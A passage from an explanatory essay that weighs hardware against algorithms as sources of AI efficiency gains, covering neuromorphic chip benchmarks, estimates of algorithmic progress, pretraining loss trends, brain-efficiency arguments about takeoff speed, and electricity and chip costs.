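Researchers can often change just one factor even when they can't fill in all four cells. Between 2018 and 2019, programmers improved how they ran the cortical model on SpiNNaker's original chips, and energy per synaptic event fell from 4.4 microjoules to 0.60, a factor of about 7. The type of chip and the simulated circuit stayed the same, so Senk and colleagues attribute the gain to software. On CPUs, the best figure fell from 5.8 microjoules to 0.33 over four years, but both the processors and the program changed. Senk and colleagues can't divide that gain between hardware and software, partly because even versions of the program from a few years ago are hard to run on new computers.

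The hardware can also change while the algorithm stays fixed. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the fruit fly's entire wiring diagram on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The model ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew as activity became sparser. This shows that the chip suits that kind of network, but it leaves open whether the fly's network is an efficient way to do what a fly does.

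When a measurement is missing, a bound may be enough. For example, a learning rule can cut the arithmetic per example by at most a factor of three on any chip. A saving measured on existing chips is a lower bound on what software can achieve on them. A range of plausible values for the missing measurement can also bound the algorithm's share, as it does for a transformer on Loihi 2.

Projections are less reliable than measurements. Senk and colleagues use a rule of thumb that simulation speed and energy efficiency improve with the square of the reduction in transistor size. By that rule, moving from SpiNNaker's 130-nanometer process to SpiNNaker2's 22-nanometer process should give a 35-fold improvement, but they expect only about 10-fold.

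These methods can answer several practical questions:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| How much energy would new software save on the chips we own? | Old and new software on those chips |
| How much would a new chip save with our present software? | The same software on both chips |
| Do we have to change both to get the saving? | All four combinations |
| Could a better learning rule close the training gap by itself? | The gap and the most that any rule could save |

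Each answer holds only for one task, one level of accuracy and one baseline. NorthPole's advantage, for example, fell from 73-fold to 2.2-fold when the comparison used a different GPU and a larger batch. The first three comparisons require measuring only the joules used on the same task, so they don't depend on how many MACs equal one synaptic event or whether sparse activity counts as hardware.

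## Have software and hardware been separate sources of progress in AI itself?

Nobody can run the brain's algorithm on a chip, but AI researchers can train old and new kinds of model with the same amount of computation and compare them. Such experiments suggest that software and hardware have not been separate sources of progress, because better algorithms help more in larger training runs. A decade of better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 20 for very small runs, and perhaps 3,000 for runs of the size typical for notable models in 2023.

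### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a score and finding how much less compute newer models need to reach it. If an old model needs 10<sup>20</sup> operations and a new one needs 10<sup>19</sup>, algorithms have improved tenfold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Ho and colleagues (2024) analyzed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used rose about 10-million-fold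 over roughly the same period. Whitfill later argued that the most efficient models also tended to be the largest, and that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of ten.

These estimates are indirect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the usual assumption as:

C = A × T

Here C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers calculate A as C/T, so A includes every improvement that compute doesn't explain. The formula assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

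Compute is also an imperfect measure of hardware progress, because it rises when a company buys more chips or runs them for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models, while Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by only about 40% a year. Together, these figures imply that the energy used for a training run has grown almost threefold a year. Counting operations also misses the savings from software such as FlashAttention, which reduces time and energy use by moving less data while doing about the same arithmetic.

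### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error:

| Improvement | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Normalizing activations before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
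| AdamW, a newer method for updating weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which represents the positions of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components (everything in the table except AdamW). Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 3.55-fold difference from the modern model, but the measured difference was only 1.33-fold. They had measured each saving with the other modern parts in place, and each part seems to save more when the others are modern too. In a swap test, this would be an interaction above 1. They compare the retro model to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse there than in a Model T. A different way of reading the training curves gives 2.7-fold instead of 1.33-fold, so the size of the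 effect is uncertain.

### Savings that grow with scale

None of these savings comes close to 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some improvements save more in larger training runs. They trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. For each kind of model, the best loss (average prediction error) at a given amount of compute closely followed a power law:

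loss − 1.9 = k × C<sup>−α</sup>

In this formula C is training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives its advantage:

LSTM's compute / transformer's compute ∝ C<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup> = C<sup>0.39</sup>

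C is now the transformer's compute, and each tenfold increase in it multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Over the range tested, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the newer components reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into more weights. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper (2022) found that weights and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. For a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, Gundlach and colleagues' formulas give 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens under Chinchilla's. The two rules perform similarly at the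 scales Kaplan tested, but their performance diverges in larger runs.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives:

| Change | Compute saving | Share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
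| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. Better training data and tokenizers, which Gundlach and colleagues left out, could explain some of the difference. For runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, they estimate a total saving of around 20-fold. They expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to deliver a 32-fold improvement in ten years, so hardware may have improved more than algorithms at that scale.

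These figures are enough for a swap test, with the amount of compute in place of the hardware. Each cell shows how much compute an LSTM would need to perform equally well:

| | Trained with 10<sup>16</sup> operations | Trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Modern transformer | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

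The algorithm accounts for 13% of the improvement if it changes before the compute does and 37% if it changes after. The interaction is 168, compared with 2.2 to 3.8 for Speck's attention module.

The large numbers depend on a long extrapolation, since 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations is about 60,000 times the compute of the largest experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can change the total saving from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so better settings might bring LSTMs closer to transformers. The figure for Chinchilla's rule comes from formulas alone, and for many models only the developer knows which rule was followed. But in all the variations Gundlach and colleagues tried, the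 two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the saving.

### How the reference algorithm changes the rate

If an improvement's saving depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and increases only the compute. Compared with LSTMs, the model's algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

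The developer in this example invents nothing, so the 63% comes entirely from using more compute, which widens the transformer's advantage over a design that nobody would use at that scale. Some of the threefold annual progress in the older estimates may also come from using more compute, because in those estimates everything that C = A × T leaves unexplained counts as algorithmic progress.

### Separating data from model design

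Improvements in training data and in model design, both kinds of software progress, have been easier to separate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained different combinations of design and text with up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold, so data accounted for 66% of the combined reduction on a logarithmic scale.

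The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the data and one for the model design explained 88% of the variation in scores, and some of the rest was noise. A developer using the 2019 model design could therefore have gained most of the benefit of the 2025 data.

Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented failures such as unstable training and running out of memory. A test that holds compute at a small, fixed amount can't measure this benefit. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text.

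### Two explanations for scale dependence

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of scale dependence with a second formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so a better algorithm helps only until A reaches T. Suppose compute (T) stays at 10 while algorithmic efficiency (A) rises from 1 to 1,000. Under C = A × T, capability (C) rises from 10 to 10,000. Under the second formula, it rises from 10 to 100 and then stops until compute increases. The choice of formula therefore affects any forecast of how far AI could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

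Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues shows conclusively that C = A × T is wrong. That seems right for the move from LSTMs to transformers, where the transformers' advantage grew within the measured range. Estimates of the formula's error for frontier models still rely on extrapolation.

Another explanation for the record is that developers' compute was growing quickly, so they looked for algorithms that worked well with a lot of it and had little reason to look for ones that made the best use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might find such algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This resembles the hardware lottery, except that the amount of hardware, rather than the type, influences the choice of algorithm. Kim and colleagues' data-saving methods are some evidence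 for this explanation, because the researchers found them while deliberately limiting the text and leaving compute unlimited.

We can't distinguish these explanations using past training runs, because compute kept growing throughout. Under either explanation, the algorithms that developers found depended on the hardware they had. Developers also needed hardware to find these algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An improvement that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a laboratory with few chips could easily miss it.

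### Current growth in computing capacity

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total available capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both figures include improvements in the chips as well as growth in the number of chips.

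The growth rate also depends on what the chips are doing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. How fast a chip generates text depends heavily on how quickly it can fetch the model's weights, so a count of arithmetic operations probably misses part of the improvement in newer chips.

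| Measure | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | You |
| Total computing capacity | 3.3-fold | Emberson |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | Li |
| Pretraining algorithms, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Algorithms at all stages of training | 3.5-fold to 10-fold | estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues |

Multiplying a hardware row by a software row would give the total growth only if the interaction were 1. The last row is especially uncertain because outsiders have had little information about the training compute of models released since 2024.

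### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens in the sample, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

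*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token by 2%, while a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

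Steady growth in compute can't explain this by itself. Under a power law, multiplying compute by the same factor every year cuts the remaining reducible loss by a fixed percentage, so the loss should fall by less each year. Either compute began to grow faster, the algorithms or data improved, or the measurement changed.

The published record doesn't show which. It plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, the new algorithms and the additional compute arrived together, and even a plot against compute would not fully separate their effects.

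The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 if OpenAI didn't correct for it. The tokenizer change would not explain a faster fall in 2026.

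Loss also leaves out much of recent progress. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

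## What would each answer imply for chips and software?

New devices take years to reach factories, while a new algorithm could run on chips that companies already own. If new devices and new algorithms save energy only when used together, somebody has to develop both. This matters only if energy limits what AI can do. Electricity is cheap enough that it rarely limits a single machine, but it could limit millions of them.

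### If most of the gap comes from the substrate

If the efficiency comes from hardware, progress would depend on how fast engineers improve devices, because no program can make a transistor behave like a synapse. Epoch AI estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of 13 to 130 in the training gap, and at that rate chips would need roughly 8 to 15 years to improve that much.

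Designing a chip can be quick. According to TMTPost's *“榨”出硅的极限* (2026), OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to get their first inference chip from design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. But factories already make ordinary transistors. A device that stored a weight and multiplied by it in the same place, as a synapse does, might also need a new manufacturing process.

A much better chip could spread quickly once factories could make it. Total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. If that growth continued and the new chip made up all sales, it would supply most of the world's AI computing within a year.

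### Cannell's argument for a slower takeoff

Cannell's claim that the brain is near the physical limits leads him to a prediction about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Brain Efficiency* compares two cases:

- If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could still improve a millionfold after matching it. Cannell puts this at about two decades of progress, which AI could compress into a much shorter time. Takeoff could then be fast.
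- If the brain is already near the limits, chips will have used up most of their possible improvement by the time they match it. Takeoff should then be slower, and human-level AI should arrive only near the end of Moore's law.

Improving a millionfold in two decades requires doubling every year. At 40% growth a year it would take about 41 years, so even the first case allows a fast takeoff only if AI greatly speeds up chip development.

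The second case depends on Cannell's disputed physics. Even if he is right, the limit applies only to the energy per operation. Developers can still use more energy in total, and the energy used for a training run has almost tripled each year. They can also find algorithms that need fewer operations.

Cannell's own figures also allow for much faster thinking. He calculates that hardware as efficient as the brain, but about a thousand times as fast, would draw about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per unit of surface as today's GPUs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a dollar an hour. If somebody built such hardware, being near the physical limits wouldn't stop AI from moving well past human ability. Nobody can build it yet, and Cannell expects that adding more of today's GPUs would provide more copies of a brain-sized network rather than a faster one.

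### If most of the gap comes from algorithms

Existing data centers could run a new algorithm as soon as programmers had written a good version of it. A frontier training run takes 90 to 900 times as many operations as a brain performs in 25 years. With an algorithm that needed only as many operations as the brain, 1,000 H100s could finish the training in three days to a month if each did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

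Cannell reached a similar figure in 2021. He wrote that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, about 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in a month or less for about $1 million. So he thinks a lack of knowledge about algorithms limits progress now, though he expects hardware to limit it after AI matches the brain.

A university or a small company could afford 1,000 GPUs, so owning the most chips would no longer keep competitors out. The largest developers would still benefit, since they could run the same algorithm on a hundred times as many chips. They would probably use the savings to train larger models, so their total energy use might not fall.

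This estimate assumes that a GPU could skip every silent neuron. If it instead updated the whole network 100 times a second, it would do about 140 times as many operations as the brain, and the saving would fall from 90–900-fold to 0.6–6-fold. Skipping blocks of silent neurons would raise it to 3–32-fold. An algorithm that relied on sparse, scattered activity could therefore lose most of its advantage on the chips already installed.

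Steven Byrnes thinks a discovery of this kind is likely and the hardware it needs is already common. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general-purpose learning algorithm that researchers haven't yet worked out and that language models don't use. People have learned to do physics and build rockets, which evolution never selected for, so their brains must have some general way of learning new subjects. Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU could run this algorithm at a human level, and even train it. He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little more research, perhaps 30 person-years or less.

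Byrnes and Cannell disagree by a factor of about 1,000 over the number of GPUs, and much of the disagreement is about memory. Cannell's 10<sup>15</sup> bits of synaptic storage would fill about 4,000 gaming GPUs with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes can be right only if a machine needs just a small fraction of that storage, for example because the brain stores the same information many times over. No experiment has shown how much of this storage a person needs to think.

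The history of AI algorithms is some evidence against Byrnes's view, since most of the measured progress came from designs that help most in large training runs. But developers had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on one GPU.

A commenter on the online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects superintelligence to need little hardware, based mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does rather than on its ability to learn from less data. Those estimates seem the better basis, since the methods found so far for learning from less text often use far more energy.

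### Objections to forecasting from the brain

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects forecasts that start from the brain's use of resources. It replies to a report for Open Philanthropy that used the brain's computation to estimate when AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky parodies this method by reasoning that the brain uses 20 watts, so human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, which they could do long ago. He argues that a brain and an AI work so differently that knowing how much energy or computation one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. Better algorithms also keep lowering the amount an AI needs.

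Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes a related argument using the history of flight. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, inefficient one would be good enough for people's purposes. Early airplanes didn't have to be as efficient as birds, because their engines supplied plenty of power. Similarly, a simple network ten times the size of a brain might be enough for transformative AI, and the human brain would look just as complicated even if that were true.

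These objections are strongest against the claim that AI must match the brain's efficiency before it can match human abilities. They are weaker against Byrnes, who uses the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough. The brain's own algorithm needs no more computation than the brain provides, though a different algorithm might need more or less. His argument is weak where it converts neurons to GPU operations, as the 140-fold penalty for silent neurons shows.

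### If algorithm and hardware have to change together

The model that Abreu and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 used more energy than a transformer to generate text on H100s. A developer who tested it only on H100s would reject it without learning how much less energy it used on Loihi 2. Similarly, a chipmaker that tested a brain-inspired chip only with transformers could reject a chip that would save energy when running a different model.

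In *The next substrate for intelligence*, a set of slides from the chip company Unconventional AI, Krishnamoorthy describes this hardware lottery as a loop in which researchers and chipmakers each favor matrix multiplication because the other does. Existing chips therefore slow the search for algorithms that would suit other kinds of chips.

A company that controls both its models and its chips can more easily break out of this loop, because it can fund a change to one that becomes useful only once the other changes too. Google already designs both. TMTPost, citing The Information, reports that Google is developing a server chip, code-named Frozen v2, with part of the Gemini models' architecture built permanently into the silicon. OpenAI's work with Broadcom shows that a developer can also get a chip designed around its needs through a partnership, without owning a chip business.

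Designing a chip and its algorithm together can also make the next change harder. If a chip built for today's model cut its energy use fivefold, the chip's owner would have no reason to adopt a new algorithm that cut energy use threefold on a GPU but couldn't run on that chip. The new algorithm might have saved far more on a chip of its own. A company can reduce this risk by building into the chip only the parts of a model that it expects to keep for several years.

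### Electricity costs and wages

Critics of the whole comparison reply that a machine could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still be worth running. That is the top of the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that slides from a 2026 Stanford workshop give for data centers. The electricity cost is easy to work out:

- 20 watts × 10,000 = 200 kilowatts
- 200 kilowatts × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour = $20 an hour

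The median US wage was about $24 an hour in 2024, so the electricity would cost a little less than a typical worker. Some critics' claim that it would cost less than the minimum wage is true only where power is cheap and the minimum is high. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine's electricity would cost $14 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of more than $16 in California.

But a 200-kilowatt machine would also need 80 Rubin GPUs, at 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the site. If each cost $40,000 and lasted four years, the GPUs would add about $91 an hour, more than four times the electricity bill. The machine would be worth running only if it did several times as much work per hour as a typical employee, or work that pays much better. Improving its efficiency would then matter mainly because it would reduce the number of chips needed for the same job.

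Power matters more as the number of machines grows:

| Power per machine | Electricity per hour | Power for a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, like a brain | $0.002 | 0.02 gigawatts |
| 1 kilowatt, Cannell's estimate for a shared network | $0.10 | 1 gigawatt |
| 200 kilowatts | $20 | 200 gigawatts |

US power plants generate a little under 500 gigawatts on average. A million machines at 200 kilowatts each would need about two-fifths of that. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 4 million full-time employees, less than 3% of the US workforce. Electricity prices would rise long before the machines replaced the rest of the workforce.

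A million machines at 1 kilowatt each would need about as much power as one large nuclear reactor produces. Three billion would use 3,000 gigawatts, and the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity. Cannell writes that the world could support billions of these machines without dramatically increasing its power production, which is too optimistic if he means electricity.

### When power supply becomes the limit

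Power could limit training sooner than it limits the use of finished models, because developers usually want a large amount of power for training in one place or a few connected places. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310,000 megawatt-hours. If the training lasted 100 days, it drew an average of about 130 megawatts. If that tripled every year, it would reach about 1.2 gigawatts after two years and 10 gigawatts after four. Supplying 10 gigawatts would take about ten large power plants, which take a utility much longer to build than chips take to order.

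Once a developer can't get more power, efficiency directly limits how much it can compute:

operations per second = available power / energy per operation

Halving the energy per operation then doubles the amount of computation. If the whole industry reached this point, hardware alone would increase its computing capacity by only about 40% a year, instead of 3.3-fold. Better devices, or algorithms that did more with each operation, would become much more valuable than they are now, when companies can add more chips.

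It is less clear when this will happen. Lightspeed's *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025) cites projections that global energy supply will constrain computing within three to four years, or around 2029. Lightspeed has invested in Unconventional AI, so it benefits if people believe this. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. On those figures, the world as a whole would still have enough electricity, and shortages would first appear as delays in connecting particular sites to the grid.

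In *Pat Gelsinger warns AI compute efficiency must jump 10,000x*, Chen (2026) reports a much larger target from Gelsinger, a former head of Intel who now works at the investment firm Playground Global. At 40% a year, a 10,000-fold improvement would take about 27 years. Playground has also invested in Unconventional AI.

Energy already limits machines that carry their own power supply. A 75-kilowatt-hour electric car battery would run a 200-kilowatt computer for about 22 minutes and a 20-watt one for about five months. A robot can avoid this limit by sending its data to a data center, but only where it has a fast and reliable connection.

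### Where the money is going

*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new kind of chip, possibly neuromorphic, modeled on the human brain. Tan was speaking at a conference held on November 12 and 13 (LMSYS, *SGLang Summit 2026*, 2026). He compared the brain's 20 watts with AI racks that draw thousands of times as much.

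If ordinary chips keep improving by 40% a year, they will be 29 times as efficient in 10 years and 156 times as efficient in 15. A brain-modeled (neuromorphic) chip would have to beat those future chips rather than today's. Intel's roadmap lists neuromorphic processors alongside quantum computers, optical links and several other technologies, according to Liang (2026), in *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs*. In an earlier interview, Tan talked mostly about nearer-term improvements such as better chip packaging, glass substrates and synthetic diamond, according to Zhang (2026), in *陈立武：英特尔的目标是“5-10年10倍”*.

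Unconventional AI aims to improve efficiency faster. Krishnamoorthy's slides give its goal as a 1,000-fold improvement in five years, or about fourfold a year. At the current rate, chips would improve only about fivefold in that time. Any such figure also depends on the task and the chip used for comparison.

Unconventional AI is betting that algorithms and hardware have to change together. It wants to run neural networks directly on the physical behavior of silicon circuits, and its slides show one example that uses oscillators. In an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Unconventional AI scores $475M to tackle AI's energy problem*, co-founder Naveen Rao argues that natural learning systems "use the intrinsic physics of whatever substrate they're on" instead of simulating learning with numbers. Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired AI Chips* reports that investors valued the company at $4.5 billion when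 they put in $475 million.

GamesBeat's *How The Biological Computing Co. will speed AI processing* describes the company's plan to speed up AI with living brain cells. This uses the brain's own hardware, so the company doesn't have to imitate a neuron in silicon. But it still has to keep the cells alive and get data in and out of them, and any comparison with a GPU should include the energy this takes.

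Flapping Airplanes, founded by Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, is betting on algorithms. It raised $180 million in seed funding to build models that learn from much less data (Harvard Department of Statistics, *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal*, 2026). Index Ventures, one of its investors, says in *Taking Flight* that the founders believe today's models could become orders of magnitude more data-efficient. Sequoia, another investor, has also funded Unconventional AI. Sequoia's David Cahn argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that AI companies have run out of internet text and are now limited more by data than by computing. He contrasts companies that look for gains from larger clusters within a year or two with research that may take five to ten years.

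A model that learned from less data wouldn't necessarily use less energy. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Smith said he suspected that data-efficient models might cost just as much to run and could even be larger, as the human brain is. Such a model could still be very useful where data is scarce, as in robotics or a company's private records, because more chips can't make up for missing examples.
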